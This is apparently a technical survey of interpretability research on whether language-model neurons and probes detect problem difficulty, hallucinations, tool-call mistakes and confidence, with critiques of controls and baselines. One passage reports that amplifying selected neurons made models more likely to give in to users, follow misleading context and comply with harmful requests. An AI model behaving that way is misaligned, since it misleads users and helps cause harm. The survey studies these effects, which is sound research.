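The explanation is untested. Zhang and colleagues report no classifier based on length, though that comparison would take minutes. Such a classifier might not reach 90%, since the published examples add only about two words to each question and questions vary in length for other reasons. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B also have massive activations, but a match in Mistral doesn't establish a match in those models. Probing the last token instead of the average would remove most of the problem.

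They also tried to change the models' behaviour through the selected coordinates. They took 500 ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly and shifted its hidden state towards its states on questions it had declined to answer. Changing only the selected coordinates made Mistral abstain on 18% of the AmbigQA questions, Gemma on 13% and Llama on 52%. When they changed every coordinate, the rates were 69%, 54% and 63%.

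The direction of the push matters as well as its size. On questions where Mistral already abstained, the same push left 95% of its responses as abstentions, while the reverse push turned 20% of them into direct answers. A random disturbance should have had similar effects in both directions.

No control applies the same push to randomly chosen coordinates. This control is especially important for a massive activation, because the model depends on it for nearly everything. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these values to zero in Mistral 7B, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, where lower is better) rose to 26 million from 5. Replacing them with their average left perplexity unchanged. The model evidently depends on these values, but hardly at all on their small variations from one text to another.

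Neurons in the strict sense can be just as critical. In Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues traced the massive activations to a feed-forward layer near the start of the network. When they zeroed the input weights of that layer's five most active neurons, out of 14,336, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 73% to 39%. Someone who had tested only difficult problems might have mistaken these neurons for difficulty-sensitive ones.

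### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues studied hidden units and compared them with random ones. For each of six models, they asked TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the answer, so that the researchers could treat filler such as "The answer is" separately.

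Gao and colleagues calculated each neuron's share, which is the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of its layer's whole output. Shares can add up to far more than 1, because contributions in opposite directions partly cancel. They averaged the shares over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. They then used an L1-penalised probe to pick out neurons whose shares were high specifically in the answer tokens of wrong answers. The other tokens served as negative examples, to avoid selecting neurons that are active all the time.

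The largest of the resulting sets, in Mistral-7B-v0.3, contained 0.035% of the model's neurons, or about 160, well below the headline figure of 0.1%. The set in Llama-3.1-8B had about nine. On new TriviaQA questions, the probes identified wrong answers with 70–84% accuracy, 14 to 20 percentage points better than probes on random sets of the same size. They also beat the random sets on biomedical and web search questions. Five of the six did so on questions about things that don't exist, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 43% there, below the 50% expected from guessing.

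Comparing the selected neurons with these random sets is a fair test of whether selection helps, but an easy one to pass. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons should find nine that outperform nine arbitrary ones, even if thousands of other sets would do equally well. A harder test would be to remove the selected neurons, repeat the search and measure how much worse the second set performs.

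Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in when a user disagreed and comply with harmful requests. There were exceptions. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, giving in to users rose and then fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. If so, the term "hallucination neuron" describes the label used to find the neurons more accurately than it describes their function. Neurons selected with difficulty labels could likewise track something broader, such as how formal or unfamiliar a problem is.

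The probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in all six base models, using the same neurons and weights. Instruction tuning changed the selected neurons less than it changed most others. Pre-training therefore seems to have created the signal. The same transfer test would show whether pre-training also created the difficulty signal.

### Five tests of a selected set

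Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and confirmed that a very small set of neurons can detect hallucinations. In Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, and eight reached 0.97 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Four neurons reached only 0.63 on the web questions of NQ-Open, and another run gave 0.70. These results can't be compared directly with the original ones, because they are reported as AUROC above chance and the originals as accuracy above that of random neurons. Cavus and colleagues nevertheless describe their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ as exceeding the original ones.

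Their three checks for duplicate neurons are among five tests of whether such a set of neurons is special. The table shows the results for the neurons from Gemma 3 4B. Cells with three values give the results for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order.

| Test | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the closest match to each selected neuron outside the set | Over about 30% have a correlation stronger than 0.7 | 70%, 100%, 100% |
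| Repeat the selection on resampled training data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Refit with an L2 penalty and take equally many top neurons | Fewer than half of the original set are included | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Suppress random neurons from the same layers | Effect similar to that of the selected neurons | 1.4 points lost on TriviaQA, against 2.4 |
| Repeat the search on other datasets and models | Almost no shared neurons | 4, 1 and 0 shared between pairs of datasets |

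The first three tests all suggest that the neurons have substitutes. Chance can't explain the correlations, since the highest expected by chance among 348,160 neurons measured on 500 questions is only about 0.21. The overlap in the second test is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six. They would have to share nine to pass the threshold of 0.7, so the test is strict for very small sets.

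The fourth test is weaker evidence for the neurons' importance than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Suppressing all nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of five correct answers per 500 questions. On BioASQ, suppressing MedGemma's seven neurons lowered the score by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it. The significance test compares suppression with no intervention, so it doesn't establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

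Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, and in MedGemma it did so more than suppression. If the neurons controlled a tendency to make things up, one might expect doubling and suppression to have opposite effects. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of this tendency because the scoring counts refusals as wrong, so a model that became less willing to guess would lose some correct answers too.

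In the fifth test, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, far more than expected from two random draws from the whole model (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷). Random draws are a weak comparison, because any search based on contributions may favour the same very active neurons, whatever the label. A better comparison would be the same search run for an unrelated property. The strongest evidence of redundancy comes from NQ-Open and BioASQ. Their sets share no neurons, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ.

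All five tests could be run on difficulty-sensitive neurons, with a few changes:

- The set has to be small, so the second test can't say anything about the printed ACTSC rule, which keeps about half of the network or more.
- The random neurons in the fourth test should match the selected ones in typical contribution as well as in layer. Otherwise, the selected neurons may do more damage just because they are more active.
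- For the fifth test, the search should be repeated with students' results on AMC problems and with the model's own success rate, not only on another set of graded problems. Neurons that appear only with MATH levels may reflect how that dataset was written and graded.

### Tool misuse

Ke and colleagues report the smallest sets of strict neurons. They looked at three mistakes a model can make with tools such as a search engine: calling a tool when none is suitable, failing to call one it needs, and calling the right one with wrong arguments. They read the first two mistakes from the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and the third from the tool call.

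One or two neurons selected by an L1 search were enough to predict a missing call, but an unnecessary call took between two and sixteen, and wrong arguments took about 128. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-4B, reducing the candidate neurons from 13,440 to 45 left the AUROC for unnecessary calls at 0.99, while reducing them from 11,126 to 41 lowered the AUROC for wrong arguments from 0.89 to 0.78.

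Part of the signal for unnecessary calls could simply be whether the prompt lists a tool. Qwen3-4B called a tool in 53% of prompts that offered none, but in only 1% of prompts that offered one unsuitable tool. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a score that registers only whether a tool is listed would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. A few neurons can easily supply that information, but the probe reached 0.99, so it must also use other information.

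The selected neurons are also largely interchangeable. Ke and colleagues refitted the probe on the same data, changing only the fitting algorithm's random seed. Only 12% of the 100 top-ranked neurons recurred for unnecessary calls, 36% for missing calls and 61% for wrong arguments. The study therefore provides evidence that a few neurons can be enough, but very little that these particular neurons matter.

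Steering with the probe's top neurons, which were the best for detection, had no more effect on behaviour than control interventions did (p = 0.24). Steering did work with a separate direction in each layer, built from the thousands of neurons with the largest contributions. At one strength, this cut Qwen3-4B's calls to non-existent tools from 53% to 11%, compared with 58% for directions built from random neurons in the same layers. No direction changed how often calls had wrong arguments.

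Steering every prompt also discouraged some calls that the model should have made, so Ke and colleagues intervened only when a detector predicted a mistake. Averaged over six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. A small detector can therefore help decide when to act, even if its neurons have no role in the behaviour. ACTSC uses its difficulty probe for a similar purpose.

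### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons, found in the last layers of several models, change how spread out the next-token probabilities are but mostly preserve the ranking of the tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced the whole route from these neurons' activation to their effect on the output.

The explanation depends on the last two steps of the forward pass, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out for Llama-style models. The model rescales the final hidden state $h$ to a standard length and then multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ to get a score for each token:

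$$\text{scores} = \frac{W h}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. An entropy neuron has an output vector $v$ that is long but that the output matrix almost ignores, so $Wv$ is close to zero. When the neuron becomes active, $Wh$ barely changes, but $h$ gets longer and $r$ increases. Every score then shrinks by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more even.

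Suppose that $r$ is 3 and $Wh$ is 12, 6 and 0 for three tokens. The scores are 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Now an entropy neuron adds a vector at right angles to $h$, with a length of 4 on the same scale. By Pythagoras's theorem, $r$ becomes 5. The scores fall to 2.4, 1.2 and 0, and the probabilities become 72%, 22% and 7%. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower.

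If the neuron works by increasing $r$, then changing its activation while holding $r$ fixed should have little effect on the output. Stolfo and colleagues tested this and found that most of the effect did pass through the rescaling step. In a follow-up, *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. They found that entropy neurons make the model less likely to copy the contradictory information from the prompt, so these neurons affect more than the model's overall confidence.

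Entropy neurons differ from difficulty neurons because uncertainty about the next token is different from uncertainty about the answer. A model can assign nearly all its probability to "Let" as the first word of its solution to a very hard problem, but split it between "The" and "We" for an easy one. Semantic entropy is a closer proxy for difficulty because it measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, counting different wordings of the same answer as one. *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, by Han, Kossen and colleagues, builds on earlier evidence that linear probes can predict semantic entropy from hidden states. Neurons that predict semantic entropy need not affect the output the way entropy neurons do.

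### How far difficulty resembles these cases

Ke and colleagues made missing and unnecessary tool calls easier to detect by training and testing their detectors only on prompts where all eight attempts had the same outcome. Gao and colleagues also left mixed cases out of training, but they tested their probes on single answers to questions, whether or not the model answered those questions consistently. A system that decides how many answers to sample also has to handle prompts with mixed outcomes.

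Testing only the easiest and hardest problems can greatly increase the AUROC. If a difficulty score has a correlation of 0.6 with true difficulty and both are normally distributed, its AUROC is about 0.96 on a test of only the easiest and hardest tenths of the problems. If the test includes every problem and divides them at the median, its AUROC is 0.78. A few neurons that separate level 1 from level 5 almost perfectly may therefore be much less useful for ordinary problems.

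There is also reason to expect that difficulty needs more neurons than a missing tool call does. At the last prompt token, the model is about to begin either a tool call or a normal reply, so the information that decides between them has to be available there. Consistent with this, all 100 top-ranked neurons for missing calls in Qwen3-4B were in the second half of the network. The difficulty of a maths problem has no comparable effect on the first word of the solution. Difficulty depends on many aspects of the problem, and the correctness of a tool call's arguments similarly depends on many things. For argument correctness, Ke and colleagues needed about 128 neurons and found no single layer that stood out.

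## Does the signal go beyond the wording and length of the prompt?

Hard problems tend to differ from easy ones in wording and topic. A probe or a neuron can therefore predict difficulty from these differences alone, and it would then fail on short, ordinary-looking questions that are hard. Hidden states usually predict difficulty better than word counts or prompt length do. However, none of the comparisons so far used problems matched for topic and wording, so they don't show where the extra accuracy comes from.

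### A topic neuron that passes for a difficulty neuron

Suppose a set of 100 problems covers two topics, and a neuron responds only to the topic. The figures are invented.

| Topic | Easy problems | Hard problems | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Counting | 10 | 40 | 1.8 |

The neuron's mean activation is 1.48 on hard problems and 0.52 on easy ones, and its AUROC is 0.80. Its correlation with difficulty is 0.6, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B. Testing it on new problems with the same mix of topics would give similar results. But its activation is the same on easy and hard counting problems, and its AUROC within either topic is 0.5.

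To check whether topic is a confound, one could compute the score separately within each topic. This would be simple for the neurons that Yoon and colleagues selected, because MATH labels every problem with its subject. But length, notation, the form of the answer and the style of a particular contest could also confound the score, and no dataset labels all of them.

### What the text predicts without a language model

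A broader check is to predict difficulty from simple features of the text and see how much better a probe does. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this on the AMC problems they used for their probes. Their baselines were question length and TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. The table gives Spearman correlations across two Qwen mathematics models and GPT-OSS-20B at three effort levels.

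| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| TF-IDF | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

Length is clearly not enough to explain the probes' scores. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (*Too long; didn't solve*, 2026) found a similarly weak correlation of 0.28 between prompt length and the average failure rate of five models on 607 problems that experts wrote to make strong models fail. In their regression, doubling the number of words was associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher. The length of the written solution had a slightly stronger correlation of 0.32, but the models never saw the solutions.

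Word counts are a more serious rival, since they recover most of the students' ranking. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to measure how much a probe adds to such a baseline. Let $\rho_O^2$ be the share of variation in the target that simple features can predict (the floor), $\rho_I^2$ the share that the whole input can predict (the ceiling), and $R_H^2$ the share that the probe predicts. Then

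$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

is the fraction of the remaining range that the probe recovers. If we use squared correlations as a rough substitute for these shares, human difficulty in Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a floor of 0.52 and a probe score of 0.76. The ceiling for AMC is unknown, but even if it were 1, the probe would recover about half of what the word counts miss. For the model's own success rate, the floor is 0.22 and the score 0.41, so the fraction is about a quarter. A lower ceiling would raise both fractions.

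Baselines that use only the prompt's text do better on other data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted the success of two Qwen coding models with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91, against 0.84–0.86 for TF-IDF. For a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, question length predicted success in a single attempt better than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68), though these figures are averages that include AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

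### Half of a probe's reading

Ishraq and colleagues compared their probes for reasoning length with two text baselines. The probes reached a correlation of 0.77–0.79 on held-out problems, against 0.60 for TF-IDF and 0.52 for twelve surface features. Expressions such as "irreducible fraction", "least" and "1000" were associated with longer predicted reasoning, and "compute" and "what is" with shorter. The number 1000 is typical of the AIME, where many problems ask for a remainder after division by 1,000 because answers must be whole numbers below 1,000. The problems came from several contests of unequal difficulty, so a predictor could do fairly well by recognising the contest.

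The twelve surface features also explain 48–50% of the variance in the probes' predictions. Difficulty itself is related to surface features, so they would explain some of the variance in even a perfect estimate of difficulty. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the probes' success comes from surface features. The remaining variance doesn't necessarily reflect difficulty either, because it could include errors and properties of the text that the twelve features don't measure.

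A partial correlation gives a better idea of what the probe adds. It measures how well the probe predicts reasoning length after we remove from both whatever the TF-IDF score explains. The probe's correlation with reasoning length is about 0.78, TF-IDF's is 0.603, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.546 with each other. If these figures apply to the same problems and behave like ordinary correlations, the result is

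$$\frac{0.78 - 0.603 \times 0.546}{\sqrt{(1-0.603^2)(1-0.546^2)}} \approx 0.67 .$$

A probe that only reproduced the word-count score would have a partial correlation of zero, so this probe is evidently doing something else.

The probe might still be predicting difficulty from vocabulary, but more accurately than the TF-IDF regression does. The regression has to learn the importance of each word from 497 problems. If "irreducible fraction" is common in those problems and "lowest terms" is rare, it learns almost nothing about the second phrase. A language model has already learned that the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a probe on its hidden states can generalise from one to the other. This would give the probe a large advantage on held-out problems even if the hidden states contained no estimate of how hard the mathematics is.

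### Stronger text baselines

Sentence embeddings reduce this advantage. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared hidden states with embeddings on a related problem, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified the tested property in 79% of cases, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences and on sentence embeddings. Hidden states can therefore contain information about a task that isn't easy to read from generic embeddings. Nobody has published the same comparison for difficulty, using deliberately misleading problems.

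The closest result is less favourable to hidden states. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, predicted the difficulty of GSM8K problems for a population of 5,000 language models. A regression on the last-token hidden state of Gemma 3 4B explained 19% of the variance on test questions. Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller text encoder from 2019, explained 36%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because fine-tuning adjusted all of RoBERTa's weights, while Gemma's stayed frozen. Still, it shows that a hidden state can omit, or at least obscure, much of the text's information about difficulty.

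Cui and colleagues' method did about as well as RoBERTa, at 37%. They showed a language model sets of easy and hard questions, asked it to describe the differences, and had another model judge which descriptions fitted each new question. For example, questions were harder if the solver had to derive a rate or percentage instead of applying a given one. Adding these yes-or-no judgements to the regression on Gemma's hidden state raised the variance explained by about 18 percentage points, so the original regression had missed information that can be put into words.

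Comparing raw scores across datasets can also be misleading under Garg's framework. In a simulated task with a known ceiling, a change in the data lowered a probe's $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.40, but it also lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The fraction recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score did not indicate a worse representation. Lower probe scores on GSM8K than on AMC could likewise mean that the text of a GSM8K problem determines less of its measured difficulty.

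### Subtracting the surface features

Huang and colleagues tried to remove surface information from the hidden states, a method called residualising. For each coordinate of the hidden state, they fitted a linear regression on the surface features, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what was left. The four surface features of each planning problem were the number of actions, the number of predicates (types of fact), a measure of how many choices each state offers, and the length of a plan that solves the problem. The table gives the mean squared error on tasks left out of training, averaged over their two kinds of difficulty (lower is better).

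| Predictor | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden state, residualised | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Four properties alone | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Task identity alone | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Residualising barely affects the 9B model. In the 27B model, it reduces the hidden state's advantage over the four properties by about four fifths, from 1.09 to 0.21. This drop does not show that the larger model's difficulty signal is mostly superficial, because plan length is not a surface feature and can't be worked out from the prompt without some planning. If the 27B model represents roughly how long a solution will be, residualising removes the kind of computed information that the test was meant to detect.

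The four properties alone predict difficulty only a little better than task identity, which is a very weak baseline here. Each test task is absent from the training data, so its label carries no information and the regression can do little more than guess an average. With only eight tasks and no error bars, the difference between the models could also be chance. Repeating the analysis without plan length would at least separate what the prompt states from what a solver has to work out.

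Residualising removes real difficulty information that varies with the surface features. It also fails to remove surface features that nobody measured or that have nonlinear effects. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids the first problem by leaving the hidden states intact. It trains one probe on the surface features and another on the surface features plus the hidden state, and counts only the second probe's improvement over the first.

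Kirin used this approach to measure the small gain from hidden states on logic puzzles. The combined probe had 24,576 inputs from the hidden states and only a few from the question. After training, the question features had 0.011% of the weight, so the probe behaved like one trained on hidden states alone. Kirin solved this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the question features afterwards. Proof depth and prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.758 for the hidden states. As with plan length, though, finding the proof depth requires some reasoning.

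### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence. The random labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

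A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network had accuracies of 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo because the network could have memorised almost any labelling. The layer that looks best can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

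For difficulty, the natural thing to memorise is the topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar confound in probes that predict whether a hidden state from one point in a model's reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early positions succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The paper used two controls, which carry over to difficulty if we replace positions with topics:

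- **One random label per topic.** Every counting problem gets the same randomly chosen difficulty, every algebra problem another, and so on. A probe that does well on this task can recognise topics.
- **Real labels, shuffled within each topic.** Each topic keeps its original proportion of hard problems. A probe that does no better on the real labels than on these has learned nothing about difficulty beyond the topic.

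The invented topic neuron fails the second test. Shuffling within topics leaves 40 hard labels among the counting problems and 10 among the algebra problems, so the neuron's AUROC stays at 0.80 and its selectivity is zero. If we shuffled the labels across all 100 problems, its AUROC would fall to about 0.5, and the neuron would wrongly appear selective. Huang and colleagues used this weaker kind of shuffled-label control. Their hidden-state probes did much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which rules out pure overfitting, but the probes could still be recognizing some broad type of problem.

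*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels with a fixed structure create an artificial problem that pure memorisation solves best. The criticism applies mainly to random labels for whole topics. A good representation should make topics easy to recognise, so a high score on that control doesn't count against a difficulty probe. Shuffling labels within topics is more informative, but it works only for groupings that someone has thought to label.

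### The same problems in 21 languages

Translation changes almost every word of a problem but not its difficulty. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to translate about 4,000 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. At every layer of four models, they trained linear probes on one language at a time to predict how difficult problems are for humans, then tested each probe on unseen problems in all 21 languages. In the table, "loss on transfer" is the average drop in correlation when a probe is tested on another language at the layer that works best for its training language.

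| Model (layers) | Same language | Other languages | Best layer, same | Best layer, other | Loss on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 30 | 16 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 23 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B (36) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 14 | 9 | 0.11 |

A probe trained in one language ranks problems in another by difficulty nearly as well as one trained in that language, when each uses its best layer. Probes on earlier layers transfer better between languages, while those on later layers do slightly better within the language they were trained in. Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form a language-independent estimate of difficulty and later refine it for the specific language. The published abstract describes the signal as "not tied to surface meaning".

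The transfer rules out a probe that relied only on particular English words, since it would be useless on Thai or Swahili problems. But translation preserves the topic, the numbers, the formulas, the form of the answer and, roughly, the relative length of the problems. The neuron that detects counting problems would transfer perfectly if it responded to counting in any language. There was also no text baseline, and even word counts might transfer to some extent, since numerals and formulas are often the same in every language.

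The pattern across layers also has a simpler explanation. Earlier research suggests that models represent many kinds of meaning similarly across languages in their middle layers and prepare words in a specific language near the end. Civelli and colleagues cite this research as support, but it also means that a topic probe would probably show the same pattern as their difficulty probe. Training topic probes on the same translations would show whether the pattern is specific to difficulty.

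The evidence for later refinement is weak. Within its own language, a probe scores only 0.007 to 0.015 lower at the layer that transfers best than at its best layer, so the later layers add very little. When scores are nearly flat across layers, small fluctuations determine which layer scores highest. In Qwen3 8B, the best layer for a single language is layer 14 of 36, which is not late. The loss on transfer is larger, and it shows that later layers store whatever the probe reads in a form that is less shared across languages.

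### Problems that look alike

A harder test than translation would be to change a problem's difficulty while keeping its wording almost the same. The shortcut in the earlier problem about 7 to the power 2026 is a cycle of only four steps. If we replace the 7 with a 3, the cycle has 20 steps. The two prompts differ by one character, so a probe that relies on topic, length or wording will rate them the same.

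Cui and colleagues showed that such rewrites can change difficulty on a larger scale. They had a language model alter GSM8K questions to add or remove one of the properties their method had identified, then tested a panel of models on both versions. Edits meant to make questions harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and 71% of them had the intended effect. Edits meant to make questions easier raised average accuracy from 26% to 58%, and 92% had the intended effect. However, some edits also change the length. One adds a fourth type of clothing, with its quantity and price, to a shopping problem that had three. A test of difficulty neurons would need control edits that add as many words without adding a step, for example by describing the colour of the shirts.

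Arithmetic puzzles give tighter control. Zeytuncu (2026), in *4OPS*, studied puzzles in which the player gets five single-digit numbers and one of 25, 50 or 75, and must reach a three-digit target with the four basic operations, using each number at most once. The puzzles combined 3,861 sets of numbers with 900 targets each, for a total of nearly 3.5 million. About 87% have a solution, and an exact solver found the fewest operations each of these needs. Zeytuncu calls a puzzle easy if it needs at most two operations, medium if three or four, and hard if five.

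With the numbers 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 25, the target 225 takes one operation, 9 × 25. The target 226 takes three, 9 × 25 + (3 − 2), because no combination of one or two operations reaches it. A classifier given only summary features of the numbers and target predicted the difficulty class with about 73% accuracy, but consistently failed to identify the easy puzzles. Medium and hard puzzles make up most of the set, so much of that accuracy may come from guessing the common classes.

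Zeytuncu also reports that the number of inputs in a shortest solution predicts difficulty perfectly. This is true by construction, because every operation combines two numbers into one, so a solution with $k$ operations always uses $k + 1$ inputs. The result therefore doesn't identify a cause of difficulty. The dataset is still useful because its labels are exact and don't depend on who solves the puzzles.

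A test of difficulty-sensitive neurons on these puzzles could go as follows:

1. Write every puzzle in the same sentence, and pair puzzles that have the same six numbers and similar targets but need different numbers of operations.
2. Match the pairs for obvious cues as well. A multiple of 25, for example, is more likely to have a short solution.
3. Let the model attempt the puzzles, and keep pairs in which it fails more often on the one that needs more operations. Otherwise the labels might not describe anything that is hard for the model.
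4. Select neurons and train the probe on some sets of numbers, and test on others.
5. Count how often the harder puzzle in a pair gets the higher score, and do the same for a text classifier that sees the digits.

A probe that uses only the matched features will be right in 50% of pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be clearly better than chance. If the probe also beat the text classifier, that would be good evidence that the hidden state contains information the model computed about the particular puzzle.

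A score of 50% would be less conclusive, because finding the shortest solution requires a search that a single pass over the prompt may not be able to complete. A model might fail to predict how hard these puzzles are and still make sensible estimates for ordinary mathematics, where training on similar problems helps. Matched rewrites of competition problems would test those estimates more fairly, though they are harder to produce in large numbers and to match exactly.

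### When reading the text is itself a computation

Apart from rounding effects, the prompt and the model's weights determine the hidden state at the last prompt token, so any estimate of difficulty made at that point is a function of the text. As Garg notes, a representation can't contain more information about a target than its input does. The contrast between "computed by the model" and "only in the text" therefore can't be taken literally, and the useful question is how much processing lies between the text and the estimate.

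Counting a prompt's characters takes almost no understanding of the problem. Recognising its topic takes more, and noticing an unstated intermediate step takes more still. For example, the easiest way to find the chance of "at least one six" is to find the chance of no sixes first. Someone who notices this has read the question closely, but has also begun to solve it. Some of Cui and colleagues' best predictors are of this kind, such as whether the solver has to set up an equation. If a probe picked up such a property, dismissing it as a surface cue would be odd, even though it is a property of the prompt.

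Evidence from early layers suggests that part of the signal needs little processing. Ishraq and colleagues' probes reached 0.69 in the first tenth of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) found something similar for Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to grade the kind of thinking a question demands. The paper's probes were better than chance from the first layers, which it attributes to characteristic vocabulary. Overall, though, the probes performed better than TF-IDF and sentence embeddings could explain.

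Bulut found that the signal in the latest token's hidden state also fades quickly once the model starts to write. A probe that predicted success at the start had an AUROC of 0.586 by the 16th token, which was indistinguishable from chance, and about 0.55 from the 32nd. Bulut describes the early signal as an echo of the prompt. The signal would fade this way if the hidden state briefly summarised the kind of problem the model had just received. The fading doesn't prove that the information is lost, because later tokens can still retrieve it from the prompt through attention.

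Claims about human difficulty and model difficulty also need different evidence. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) divides the information in a hidden state into question-side information, such as the subject area, which is the same for every model, and model-side information, which is about what a particular model knows. How hard students find a problem is entirely question-side, so a probe for it can rely on the question alone. But if neurons track the model's own chance of success, they should also pick out, among problems that look equally hard, the ones that this model tends to get wrong and other models don't.

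## Does the model use the signal?

A model can contain a good estimate of difficulty without that estimate affecting its behavior. Models tend to write longer reasoning on harder problems, but this doesn't by itself show that they use such an estimate, because harder problems also take more steps. A model will write more lines to add twenty numbers than to add three, even if nothing in the network estimated the size of the task beforehand.

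Several groups have pushed hidden states along a direction related to difficulty or length to test whether this changes the model's behavior. Some of these interventions changed accuracy or length, but the most carefully controlled one changed neither. Yoon and colleagues report no intervention on the difficulty-sensitive neurons themselves.

### Why a readable signal may do nothing

Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state both rise with difficulty, but later layers respond only to the second. A probe on the first coordinate will predict difficulty well, yet changing that coordinate will not affect the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal, meaning they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to what the model writes.

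In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the outputs of four models respond to small changes in the hidden state. Most of the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, and these directions varied from one text to another. A probe's direction can predict difficulty even if it lies mostly outside this small set, where changes have relatively little effect on the output.

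Steering and ablation both test for a causal connection. For a hidden state $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h - m)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the dose and $m$ is the average of $v \cdot h$ over many prompts. If a hard problem has a reading of 3 and the average is 1, steering with a dose of 2 raises the reading to 5. Ablation resets it to 1, so the problem no longer stands out along that direction.

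Steering can show that a direction changes behaviour, but not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own steering results. Steering and erasure can also give different results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, steering along a failure signal didn't correct the model's mistakes, but erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the signal overlapping heavily with information the model needs for the task.

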